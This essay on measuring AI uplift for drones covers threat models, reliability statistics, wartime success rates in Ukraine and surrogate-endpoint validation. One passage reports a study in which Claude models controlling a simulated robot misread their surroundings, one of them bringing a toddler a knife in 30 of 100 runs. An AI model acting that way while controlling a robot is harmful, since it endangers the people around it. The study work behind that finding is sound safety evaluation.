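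Researchers can answer this objection by taking the stressors from a threat model, a written account of who might use the drone, for what, where, and against what defences. Tests for someone spying on a neighbour might include garden trees and ordinary local wind, but no jamming or decoys. Signal loss could be the most important test for an organised group attacking a protected site. Researchers can set the wind levels from local weather records, for example using the typical speed and the speed exceeded on one day in twenty.

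People can still disagree about the threat model, but they can argue about specific conditions. If a study publishes its results for each condition, a reader who expects more wind or fewer decoys can reweight them. Researchers should choose the conditions before seeing any results and keep some of them secret from the teams.

A threat model will still omit some things, such as the leaves in Finland, and in wartime both sides keep changing their jamming and decoys. Running some flights in real places and recording every unexpected cause of failure would help fill the gaps.

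### Whether AI help makes drones more robust

No controlled study has measured whether people build more robust drones with an AI model than without one. The flight experiments above compare navigation systems and controllers that specialists built. Several of those systems use machine learning in flight, but the experiments don't measure how much access to an AI model helps a team with its work.

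The closest evidence is limited. In Project Fetch, software written with Claude's help had trouble with a green ball on green grass, but this was a single incident on one team. Holder's simulated control task varied the drone's mass but had no comparison group.

AI assistance could plausibly make a drone more robust or less. Karhunen and colleagues raised their drone's success in the difficult forest from 6 of 15 flights to 15 of 15 at the lower speed, largely by fixing software faults. One fault produced invalid commands that turned the motors off, and another made the planned route keep switching direction. An AI model might help a less experienced team find and fix such faults sooner. But Karhunen's team found these faults through repeated flights in dense forest. A team that uses a model to get a prototype working quickly, and then tests it only in the open, might never see them.

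An uplift study could settle the question by flying each team's final version in both calm and difficult conditions. The study should give every team the same number of practice flights in difficult conditions, or at least record how many each team made. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the model improved the software directly or only gave the team more time to test it.

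## Whether a demonstration predicts performance in use

People who favour measuring time or task success generally expect a drone that has worked once to work dependably soon, so they treat the first success as the main warning. Those who favour measuring reliability and robustness think most of the work comes after the first success.

Anthropic sees a pattern, first in cybersecurity and now in robotics, that suggests progress will be quick: models begin by helping people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the job alone. In Project Fetch, this shift took less than a year for programming the robot dog, though the newer model still couldn't make the dog fetch the ball. Anthropic also points out that the tasks left out the harder, low-level parts of robot control, such as designing how a machine turns a goal into motor movements.

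### A reporter's drone

*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes reporter Matt Smith's attempt to build an autonomous attack drone with advice from AI chatbots. Smith wanted to show that almost anyone could do it. The project took months, most of them spent on hardware. Wiring diagrams were missing or wrong, and the chatbots were bad at guessing when Smith had misplaced a wire. Smith ended up hiring several people with drone or electronics experience, including one to interpret another's advice.

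The software took much less time to develop. In one day, Smith used a chatbot to produce code that detected and tracked a moving target. The article doesn't describe any flight that used this code.

The drone crashed several times, once on a windy day, before Smith could fly it by hand and land it gently. It then flew a programmed route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, traced the route correctly in latitude and longitude, and came down within a few feet of its launch site. But it could not gauge its altitude, so it hit the ground at high speed and broke.

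| Measure | Score for Smith's drone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a working prototype | Not finished after several months | No flight completed the whole task |
| Task success rate | 0 of 1, or 1 of 1 | Failure if the drone had to land safely, success if it only had to follow the route on a map |
| Reliability | Somewhere between 0% and 79% | 95% Wilson interval for one failed autonomous flight |
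| Robustness | Unknown | One failure in wind, before the drone had flown properly in any conditions |

The detection software took one day, but the whole project took several months. That difference is the most informative part of the case, though much of it comes from Smith's decision to assemble an aircraft from parts. Project Pilot and Project Fetch used ready-made machines. An uplift study has to specify whether the project it is timing includes building the machine, because the two kinds of project could give very different results.

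The case can't show how much the chatbots helped, because nobody knows how far Smith would have got with the hired experts and an ordinary web search, or with the chatbots and no experts. It is also a single attempt, and even if 60% of similar beginners would succeed, a study of one would find a failure 40% of the time. The case does show that a person can have working detection code and still be a long way from a working drone.

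Optimists and sceptics about progress can both cite the crash as evidence. An optimist would call the altitude problem a single mistake that a specialist might fix in an afternoon. A sceptic would reply that it was only the first fault to appear, since Smith never got to test the tracking code in the air or repeat the flight. The crash made it harder to find out who was right, because a failed flight, unlike a failed simulation that wastes only a few seconds, can destroy the aircraft and delay the tests that would reveal the next fault. Smith expects attempts like this to succeed within a few years at most, unless effective regulation arrives first.

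### Demonstrations that led to regular use

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) covers a larger set of cases, assessing how far commercial robots had progressed on 14 tasks by early 2026. A count of its verdicts shows a clear split by type of task.

| Stage reached | Industrial and household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | 2 | 0 |
| Significant limits in the lab | 5 | 0 |
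| Validated in the lab | 3 | 0 |
| Pilot use | 0 | 2 |
| Production use | 1 | 1 |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use: carrying a person through a large building, delivering food and inspecting things underwater. Of the eleven other tasks, only picking and placing warehouse goods had. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation is more forgiving. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass, and navigating doesn't require it to manage the forces of touching an object.

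This suggests that a successful drone flight is better evidence of future performance than a successful demonstration by a robot arm. But delivery drones avoid most obstacles by flying above them, and their operators keep to small areas. A drone indoors has much less room for error, as Project Pilot's flight into a wall showed. Delivery drones are also products of specialist companies, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly a small team with an AI model could get from a first flight to regular use.

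How well a demonstration predicts performance in use depends heavily on how it was done. DYNA Robotics' napkin-folding robot ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. If the folds were independent, that record supports a true rate of roughly 98.6% to 99.7%. In commercial use, the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. The two measures aren't identical, but the long demonstration was a good guide to performance on similar work.

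A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected that the company had trained it on that particular lock. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across a set of similarly difficult tasks. One impressive video from that set would have given a viewer little idea of how the robot would handle another door.

*What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026), a wider survey, finds a large gap between what robots can do and what people use them for. It estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. The second figure covers all job tasks, not just physical ones, but that explains only a small part of the difference. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to take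 40 years to reach 10%.

The 0.3% is weak evidence about hostile drones because it compares the cost of a robot with a worker's wage, and someone planning an attack may not be replacing a worker. The qualifier "mostly in limited settings" is more relevant because it means that robots can do many of their tasks only in simple surroundings. Progress has also been slow. Over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to cover half of what remains now.

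Armies have had strong reasons to adopt full autonomy faster, but they still make little use of it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who helps lead a group campaigning for limits on robot weapons, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that full autonomy in Ukraine isn't very reliable or often used. Her assessment is more credible because campaigners have little reason to play down the technology.

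A drone that performs poorly in use can still do harm. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, relays a New York Times report of an experimental AI-guided drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target, which would count as a failure in a log of task success, but it exploded and killed three people.

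### From simulation to real flight

Most drone benchmarks run in simulation, so their value depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. Researchers can check this by testing the same systems in both settings and calculating the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

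The drone studies described earlier tested too few systems to estimate the correlation between demonstration results and performance in use. Park and colleagues, for example, tested only two models in real flight. With two systems, the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so it carries almost no information. The next table shows how uncertain an observed correlation of 0.8 would be with more systems.

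| Systems tested in both settings | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Too few real flights will also make a good simulator look worse than it is. Suppose the systems' true success rates average 70% and typically differ from that average by 20 percentage points. If each system makes only ten real flights, even a simulator that predicts the true rates perfectly would show a correlation of about 0.84 with the flight results, because of chance. With 50 flights each, the correlation would be about 0.96.

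Success rates in simulation and real flight can be highly correlated even when performance is much worse in real flight. If four systems score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in simulation and 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in real flight, the correlation is exactly 1. The simulator ranks the systems correctly but overstates every success rate by 40 percentage points, so an evaluator could use it to choose the best system but would be badly misled about how dangerous that system is.

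Correlations can also weaken as technology changes. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, compares the coding scores of 21 language models with their ratings on robot-control benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, based on the trend among models released before October 2026. On Playground's scale, this makes its odds of outscoring a given rival about nine times the predicted odds. Playground believes that AI developers have begun training their models specifically for robots. Similarly, a simulator that predicted the real-world performance of last year's drone software could fail to predict that of this year's.

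A model that gives the right answer in a written test can still act wrongly when it controls a robot, even a simulated one, because it misreads the scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, each presented both as a written description and as a task for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version. When they controlled the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to expose failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

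A simulator can help a builder even if it doesn't predict real performance well. During Project Pilot, Fable 5 made its own rough model of the space where the drone would have to follow someone. Anthropic and Andon Labs report that this model differed from the real test environment but helped Fable 5 catch some easy bugs.

### How fast the gap is closing

Recent results support the expectation that first successes quickly become dependable. On five robot benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. On Drone-Bench, consistent success came about six months after the first success. Bloj reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had passed the one subtask that Fable 5 had failed.

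Faster progress doesn't necessarily shorten the delay between first and consistent success. If first successes arrive sooner but consistent ones still follow six months later, the share of tasks that models complete consistently will rise quickly while the delay stays the same. The six-month figure also covers only tasks on which models have become consistent. Fable 5 had passed one Drone-Bench subtask in its best run but not on average, so the delay for that subtask was still growing.

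An 80% success rate is also well short of what many users need. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots in regular use succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. The last few percentage points could take months or years, depending on how success rates improve. This is easiest to see with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

Playground reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Playground projects that this will rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, or to about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, from 1/9 to 9, which is 6.3 doublings in 12 months. Going from 10% to 25% takes 1.6 doublings. If the odds kept doubling at those rates, the later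 stages would take the following times.

| Improvement in success rate | Doublings of the odds | At the recent pace | At the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 3.2 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 50% to 90% | 3.2 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 90% to 99% | 3.5 | 7 months | 26 months |
| 99% to 99.9% | 3.3 | 6 months | 25 months |

If this arithmetic holds, there is no special final hurdle, and each stage takes about as long as the one before. Reliability growth curves instead imply that each doubling of the time between failures needs more testing than the last. The two sides disagree mainly about which pattern drone autonomy will follow. A new AI model might remove many faults at once, including some that nobody has seen yet, but it can't find hardware faults such as a loose connector by writing better code.

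The recent pace is a risky basis for a forecast because it was measured over less than three months, and much of the gain came from two models released eight days apart. Rabanser and colleagues found that the consistency of AI agents improved much more slowly over two years, though the models they tested were older. The 80% threshold also barely tests the last two rows of the table. Progress from occasional to frequent success seems to have become fast, but there is still little evidence about progress from frequent to near-certain success.

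### A test that could settle it

Researchers could follow drone teams beyond their first success. Each team would build a drone for the same task, and the researchers would record the day the drone first completed a real flight. The team would then keep improving the drone for up to a year. At regular intervals, the team would submit a version for 46 flights in ordinary wind on new courses, with no changes allowed during the test. The drone would pass if it failed no more than once. A drone needs to be about 98% reliable to have a three-in-four chance of passing. The researchers should confirm each pass with a second set of flights, in case the first was luck.

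If most teams passed within six months of their first success, and teams using newer models passed sooner, a single demonstration should be treated as an early warning. If most were still failing after a year because new faults kept appearing, the first success would be a poor guide to performance in use. The results should include teams that never pass, recorded as unfinished.

The study should also include teams without an AI model. A model might halve the time to a first flight but not shorten the months of testing that follow. In that case, a study that ended at the first flight would greatly overstate how much sooner a team could have a reliable drone.

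## Whether large numbers make up for unreliable drones

Drones may stay unreliable long after their first success, but someone with plenty of cheap ones doesn't need every flight to work. People who make this argument would judge danger by the cost of each success, the number of drones someone can fly and the number of people who could build them. Their opponents reply that drones often fail together for the same reason, in which case having more of them doesn't help.

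### Cost per success

If a drone costs *c*, makes one flight and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. Suppose a rescue service uses disposable drones to drop lifejackets. A $1,000 drone that succeeds on 30% of flights is cheaper per success than a $5,000 drone that succeeds on 90%, at $3,333 compared with $5,556.

The ranking reverses if the service loses drones only when their flights fail. It then loses (1 − *p*)/*p* drones per success, which costs $2,333 with the cheap drone and $556 with the expensive one. Cheap, unreliable drones therefore make the most sense when the service doesn't expect to get them back.

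The average can also mislead someone who needs a success on a particular day. At a 30% success rate, the service needs an average of 3.3 flights per success, but nine flights for a 95% chance of at least one success, even if the flights are independent.

According to an analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026), armies need large numbers of small attack drones to make up for their uneven results, but these numbers put a heavier load on supply lines. Each drone also typically needs its own pilot, and experienced pilots are scarce. Software that let one person run ten drones could therefore matter more than software that made each drone somewhat more reliable. An uplift study could record how many drones one person can operate as well as how often each succeeds.

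### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a team sends ten drones to look for a missing hiker, and each has a 30% chance of success. If the flights are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one drone finds the hiker. But if success depends only on whether fog hides the ground, all ten succeed or all ten fail, and the chance stays at 30%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition makes many flights fail together.

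Most real cases fall between the two. In a simple model, a shared cause stops every flight with probability *b*. Otherwise, each flight succeeds independently with probability *q*. The average success rate is (1 − *b*)*q*, and the chance of at least one success in *n* flights is (1 − *b*)(1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*).

| Chance that a shared cause stops every flight | Success rate otherwise | At least one success in three flights | At least one success in ten flights |
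|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 30% | 43% | 57% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 47% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Every row has the same average success rate, 30%, and therefore the same cost per success, so this measure doesn't distinguish failures with a shared cause from independent ones. Adding drones brings the chance of at least one success closer to 1 − *b* but never above it.

Shared causes also make it more likely that every flight succeeds. If the ten flights are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.0006%, but if one condition decides them all, it is 30%. Someone worried about the worst outcome should be more concerned when the flights share a cause, even though the average number of successes is three in both cases.

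Some shared causes of failure also go away on their own. If each day independently has a 50% chance of fog, a team that can search on three days has an 88% chance of at least one clear day. But a software fault stays in every copy of the program until someone finds and fixes it. Separate teams that used the same AI model might also make the same mistake, although nobody seems to have tested this with drones.

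Researchers can look for shared causes by flying drones in groups and counting the groups in which every flight fails. If flights are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, all the flights would fail in about 3% of groups of ten. If that happened in 4 of 20 groups, a shared cause would be the likely explanation. Groups of ten are expensive, but researchers can find the same pattern with smaller groups if they fly enough of them.

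### What one drone team counted

The war in Ukraine provides by far the most evidence on using drones in large numbers. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of individual flights. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew small, single-use attack drones by radio while watching their video. In 43% of sorties, the team's drone hit the intended target and its charge went off.

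That percentage leaves out requests the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. With those included, the success rate was between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team declined between 30% and 53% of requests.

| Outcome | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Success | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the charge didn't go off | About 10% |
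| Lost to jamming by the team's own side | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Other failures, such as collisions and flat batteries | Up to about 10% |

Enemy jamming caused more than half of the failures, and those failures came in clusters. Jajcay writes that flying became "effectively impossible" when enemy jammers were on, and that jamming by the team's own side could ground its drones for hours. Darkness and bad weather also stopped many drones at once. Ten sorties flown in the same hour were therefore far from independent attempts.

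The team's cost per success depends on what counts as a success. Each sortie used about $500 of equipment, so at a 43% success rate each success cost about $1,163. But most sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Drones did something that no other weapon could have done in fewer than one mission in ten. If that share was 5%, each such success cost about $10,000. About a quarter of the drones also had a fault that prevented takeoff. The team reused many of these for parts, but if it had salvaged nothing, a success by the first definition would have cost about $1,550.

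These percentages come from one team, and Jajcay doesn't give the number of sorties, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The low success rates support Jajcay's advice that NATO armies not buy such drones. But Jajcay also calls the team's success rate "not bad" on the face of it, and much of the essay's criticism is that other weapons could have done most of the same jobs more cheaply.

### Machine guidance

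*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the American research institute CSIS, gives much higher success rates. Pilots told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. According to the report, software that flies the final approach after a person has chosen the target raises success from 10–20% to 70–80%, and a task that used to take eight or nine drones often takes one or two.

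The two claims agree. A success takes an average of 8.3 drones at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. The report's summary that success becomes "three to four times" more likely is cautious, because its ranges imply a 3.5- to 8-fold increase.

The evidence behind the percentages is weaker because they come from interviews, with no count of sorties, and some interviewees work for companies that sell the software. CSIS reports that several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but buyers and sellers of a new technology may both want it to look good. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the better units may have received the software first.

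It is also unclear what the 70–80% is a share of. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough for the pilot to choose a target and use the guidance software, and 38 of those hit it. Then 76% of the drones that used the software succeeded, but only 38% of those launched did. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", which is easier than striking an exact point.

If the improvement is even half as large as reported, it supports both sides. It would greatly reduce the number of drones needed per success, as advocates of large numbers would expect. It would also do this by removing a shared cause of failure, the radio link, which supports those who think shared failures matter most.

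Decoys remain a problem for guided drones. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage confuse both recognition software and people, and that developers have to keep retraining the software as the other side changes its decoys and camouflage. CSIS gives no rates for missed targets or false identifications, so the effect of decoys is much harder to judge than the effect of jamming.

### Results against strong defences

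Success rates are far lower for long-range drones sent against defended sites. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-protected target, about ten arrive. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, each arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million. The damage is often negligible, so the cost per strike that causes significant damage is higher.

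The main cause of failure here is Russian air defence. The figures come from Ukrainian officers and armed forces data. Ukraine has little reason to understate its success in public, although low success rates could help it argue for better weapons. The figures also support RUSI's own recommendation that Ukraine's partners disrupt the production of Russian air defences.

Ukraine's long-range drone campaign has had an effect despite its low success rate. In the RUSI Journal, Plichta found that such drones severely harmed Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, even though they were vulnerable to air defences. According to an Associated Press report summarised in *Only 5-9% of Ukraine's long-range strikes penetrate Russian air defences*, Ukraine made three times as many long-range strikes in July 2026 as in January, and the strikes have contributed to fuel shortages.

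The 5–9% estimate in that report comes from Jack Watling, who works at RUSI, so it doesn't independently confirm the institute's earlier figure. In RUSI's *Trump told Ukraine it had no cards* (2026), Watling says such a campaign works "above a certain threshold" but Ukraine may not reach it. If there is a threshold, the total number of successes matters as well as the cost of each one.

The success rate can also depend on how many drones fly at once. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes the view that larger Russian launches in 2025 overloaded air defences and raised the hit rate. Tests of single flights would miss this effect. One of those launches included 728 drones and decoys, and counting decoys can distort the rate. In a hypothetical example, a defender stops 630 of 700 aircraft, or 90%. If 300 were unarmed decoys and all 70 that got through were armed, the defender stopped only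 330 of the 400 armed ones, or 82.5%.

### Hits without a denominator

The largest numbers from the war are the least useful for measuring reliability. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that drone units had hit more than 800,000 verified targets since January (Шподарева, 2026, *Дрони стали головною зброєю*, "Drones have become the main weapon"). By September he was crediting drones with over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

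Neither number is a success rate. It would have taken about 1.9 million sorties to score 800,000 hits at the 43% success rate that Jajcay recorded, and about 5.3 million at 15%. Production totals don't show how many sorties were flown, because some drones fly many times and others never take off. Fedorov also had an interest in showing that the drone programme worked.

The totals are still good evidence that unreliable drones can do enormous damage when a country makes them by the million, but they are weak evidence of how much damage a person who can afford ten could do.

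### How quickly success rates change

Success rates from a war go out of date quickly. RUSI reports that close to 70% of Ukraine's guided rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, because Russia had learned to track and intercept them with its air defences. At those rates, the average number of rockets per hit rose from 1.4 to 12.5. These figures are for rockets, but they are a reason not to treat drone success rates as permanent either.

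Russia's drones have gone through similar cycles. Re: Russia (2025) cites data from Ukraine's armed forces showing that Ukraine stopped 94% to 97% of them between August 2024 and February 2025, but 82% in May 2025. The share getting through therefore rose from at most 6% to 18%. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIX* reports that interception fell again, from 90.1% in June 2026 to 86.8% in July, mainly because Russia had begun to use faster drones. This led to 160 more hits on infrastructure.

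Russia's newest jet-powered drones were even harder to stop. Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September, and by early December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80%. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports both rates. If they are comparable, Russia would now have to launch 2.25 times as many jet drones as in September to get the same number through. It may try to do so. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Ukrainian claims that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons.

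The September figure came from Ukraine's president and the December one from its commander, Drapatyi. Both gain from showing progress, but Drapatyi also complained of a missile shortage, which gave him a reason not to present the problem as solved.

Because success rates shift so much, a team's recovery time is a good candidate for a fifth outcome measure. Researchers could define it as the time from a change in conditions until the success rate returns to a stated share of its old level. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the ability to design, field and adapt drones quickly one of the main things that determine how effective they are in battle.

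Recovery time and robustness can rank two systems differently. In an invented example, two drones each succeed on 80% of flights until the markers they look for change colour.

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate just after the change | 20% | 50% |
| Time until the team restores it to 80% | 2 days | 21 days |
| Average success rate over the next 30 days | 76% | 59% |

Drone B is more robust, but Drone A succeeds more often over the month because its team fixes the problem sooner. An AI model could plausibly help a lot with such fixes, since it can rewrite software quickly. A study could test this by changing the conditions partway through and timing each team's recovery. Some teams wouldn't recover before the study ended, and researchers would have to record them as unfinished. Ukraine's defence against jet drones would currently count as unfinished, because its success rate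 of 80% is still below the 95% to 100% it achieves against older models.

Recovery doesn't always come from better software. According to Drapatyi, F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine shoots down. The measure also suits a long contest between organised groups much better than a single attempt by one person. In a long contest, one side's success may even lead the other to adapt and reverse it. Justin Bronk of RUSI, quoted by Forces News, argues that Ukraine's focus on drones has driven Russia to improve its defences against them.

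### Whether AI help adds much

Holder gives two reasons for doubting that uplift is the main danger: one drone can do only limited harm, and a motivated person could have built one in 2022. Neither depends on success rates. The second rests on the view that the field is "not that hard", because the necessary knowledge is in a few hundred lines of well-documented code and doesn't take years in a laboratory to acquire. If the knowledge is that easy to acquire, an AI model adds little.

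The limit on harm applies to each drone, but total harm also depends on how many people can build drones, how many each person can fly and how often they succeed. AI help could raise all three. Holder accepts part of this, warning that newer models could let one operator command vast swarms in ordinary language.

The claim about 2022 concerns unusually motivated people. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who might want such a drone, 10 could have built one in 2022 and 50 could with a model's help. The model would have made no difference to the first 10, but it would have raised the number of capable people fivefold. The measures should therefore include the number of capable actors, although an uplift study can estimate only the share of its participants who succeed, not how many other people would try.

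In Matt Smith's failed attempt, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the detection code took a day and the aircraft took months. This suggests that "not that hard" fits the code better than the aircraft.

Elke Schwarz argues that the feared capability isn't much use yet. She told the same magazine that full autonomy in Ukraine is unreliable, little used and "not that desirable". Her last point makes low use weaker evidence of unreliability, because an army may keep people in control for other reasons. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces wanted people to keep making the decisions to attack. In 2024 they had begun buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million built that year.

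In March 2025, CSIS said that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Reports from 2026 suggest that this is changing. The reported strike by an AI-guided Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia came in July 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also mentions a Ukrainian general's claim that Russia had turned one of its long-range drones into a weapon that finds and strikes targets without outside commands.

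These reports are good evidence that autonomous attacks are possible, but they don't refute Schwarz's claim that such attacks were unreliable and uncommon. Without knowing the number of attempts, we can't tell whether one deadly strike reflects a success rate of 5% or 95%.

### From trained units to novices

The "AI" in the comparison of 10–20% with 70–80% is a small program on the drone that recognises and follows a target. Specialist companies built it, sometimes with battlefield footage, and soldiers received it ready-made. The comparison shows what good guidance software can do, but none of these wartime figures measures how much a chatbot would help a novice write such software.

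Soldiers also have advantages that a novice lacks. Jajcay's team had a navigator and information from other aircraft, and someone else supplied its drones. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, both sides had years of experience with small military drones before February 2022. Ordinary pilots succeed 10–15% of the time and highly skilled pilots 30–50%, which suggests that skill can roughly triple the success rate.

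Ukraine's specialist drone forces make up 2.5% of its military personnel and get credit for 35% of hits, according to Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces"). That is 14 times their share of personnel. The difference may reflect an even larger effect of skill, but it is harder to interpret because most other soldiers don't fly drones at all, and the specialists may also get more and better equipment.

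Guidance software can replace some of this skill. CSIS reports that people learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay describes a basic piloting course of about five weeks. This is the best wartime evidence that software could increase the number of capable people, but it only covers using a finished product, which is a different task from making one.

Novices might face easier conditions in other ways, since few places outside a war have constant jamming. If the sorties that Jajcay's team lost to jamming by either side had succeeded as often as the rest, the team's success rate would have been 65% instead of 43%. A novice's lack of skill would lower the rate and the calmer setting would raise it, but the wartime data can't show which effect would be larger.

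The share of drones that never took off may carry over better, because it depends more on parts and assembly than on the enemy. A quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received were faulty even though organised workshops had built them, and a beginner working alone would probably do no better. An uplift study that gives every team a ready-made aircraft would not measure these failures.

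## Which early measures can stand in for harm

War records include data on real harm, but they don't compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. An experiment can make that comparison, but researchers can't let participants hurt anyone, so every outcome in an uplift study is a surrogate measure, which researchers use in place of harm because they can collect it earlier and more easily.

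Medical researchers have for decades relied on surrogates such as blood pressure, which are quicker to measure than how patients feel, function or survive. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, explain that trials of those final outcomes need a lot of resources, which tempts researchers towards smaller, shorter and cheaper designs. A drone study that stops at the first successful flight also saves time, with a similar risk that the early measure may not predict harm.

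### The CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate measure had already responded as intended. They then randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo.

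The drugs increased deaths. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of them, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Extra heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs reduced those beats, but they also did harm in some other way.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied this result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions that the trial did not cover. The link between a surrogate and an outcome can hold for one treatment in one group of people but fail for others. In drone research, a link that holds for novices using one AI model may not hold for engineers, or for next year's model.

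### Why correlation isn't enough

Drone teams that finish early probably also tend to build better drones, because skilled engineers do both. That correlation would exist even if finishing early did not improve the drone. If an AI model helps unskilled teams finish early without making them better at finding faults, an early finish stops being a sign of quality.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a stricter requirement. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To meet this requirement, the surrogate has to "capture" the treatment's whole effect. Once researchers know how the surrogate turned out, knowing who received the treatment should tell them nothing more about the true outcome. For a simple yes-or-no outcome, this means

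P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*),

where *T* is the true outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment group.

In this invented example, each group has 100 teams, and a drone counts as dependable if it later passes a long field test.

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the demonstration | 40 | 80 |
| Passed, and later dependable | 20 (50% of those) | 24 (30% of those) |
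| Failed the demonstration | 60 | 20 |
| Failed, but later dependable | 6 (10% of those) | 2 (10% of those) |
| All dependable drones | 26 | 26 |

In both groups, teams that passed the demonstration were much more likely to build a dependable drone later than teams that failed it. But access to the model doubled the number of successful demonstrations and did not change the number of dependable drones. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a dependable drone when the team had a model, so the demonstration fails Prentice's rule.

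*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers often check for a surrogate. The treatment has to affect both the true outcome and the surrogate, and the two have to be correlated. The treatment's effect on the true outcome must also no longer be statistically significant once researchers adjust for the surrogate. A small study can meet this last condition by accident, because it has too few participants to detect whatever effect remains.

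Statisticians respect these criteria but rarely find them easy to apply. Molenberghs (2002) notes that they are hard to verify, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls full capture a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

Trial-level validation is a less demanding test, in which researchers check across many trials whether a larger effect on the surrogate goes with a larger effect on the true outcome. Alonso and co-authors argue that using several trials overcomes some of the limits of a single one, but that statistics alone can never settle whether a surrogate is valid. Drone researchers can't start this kind of validation because no controlled study has measured AI's effect on both an early result and later performance.

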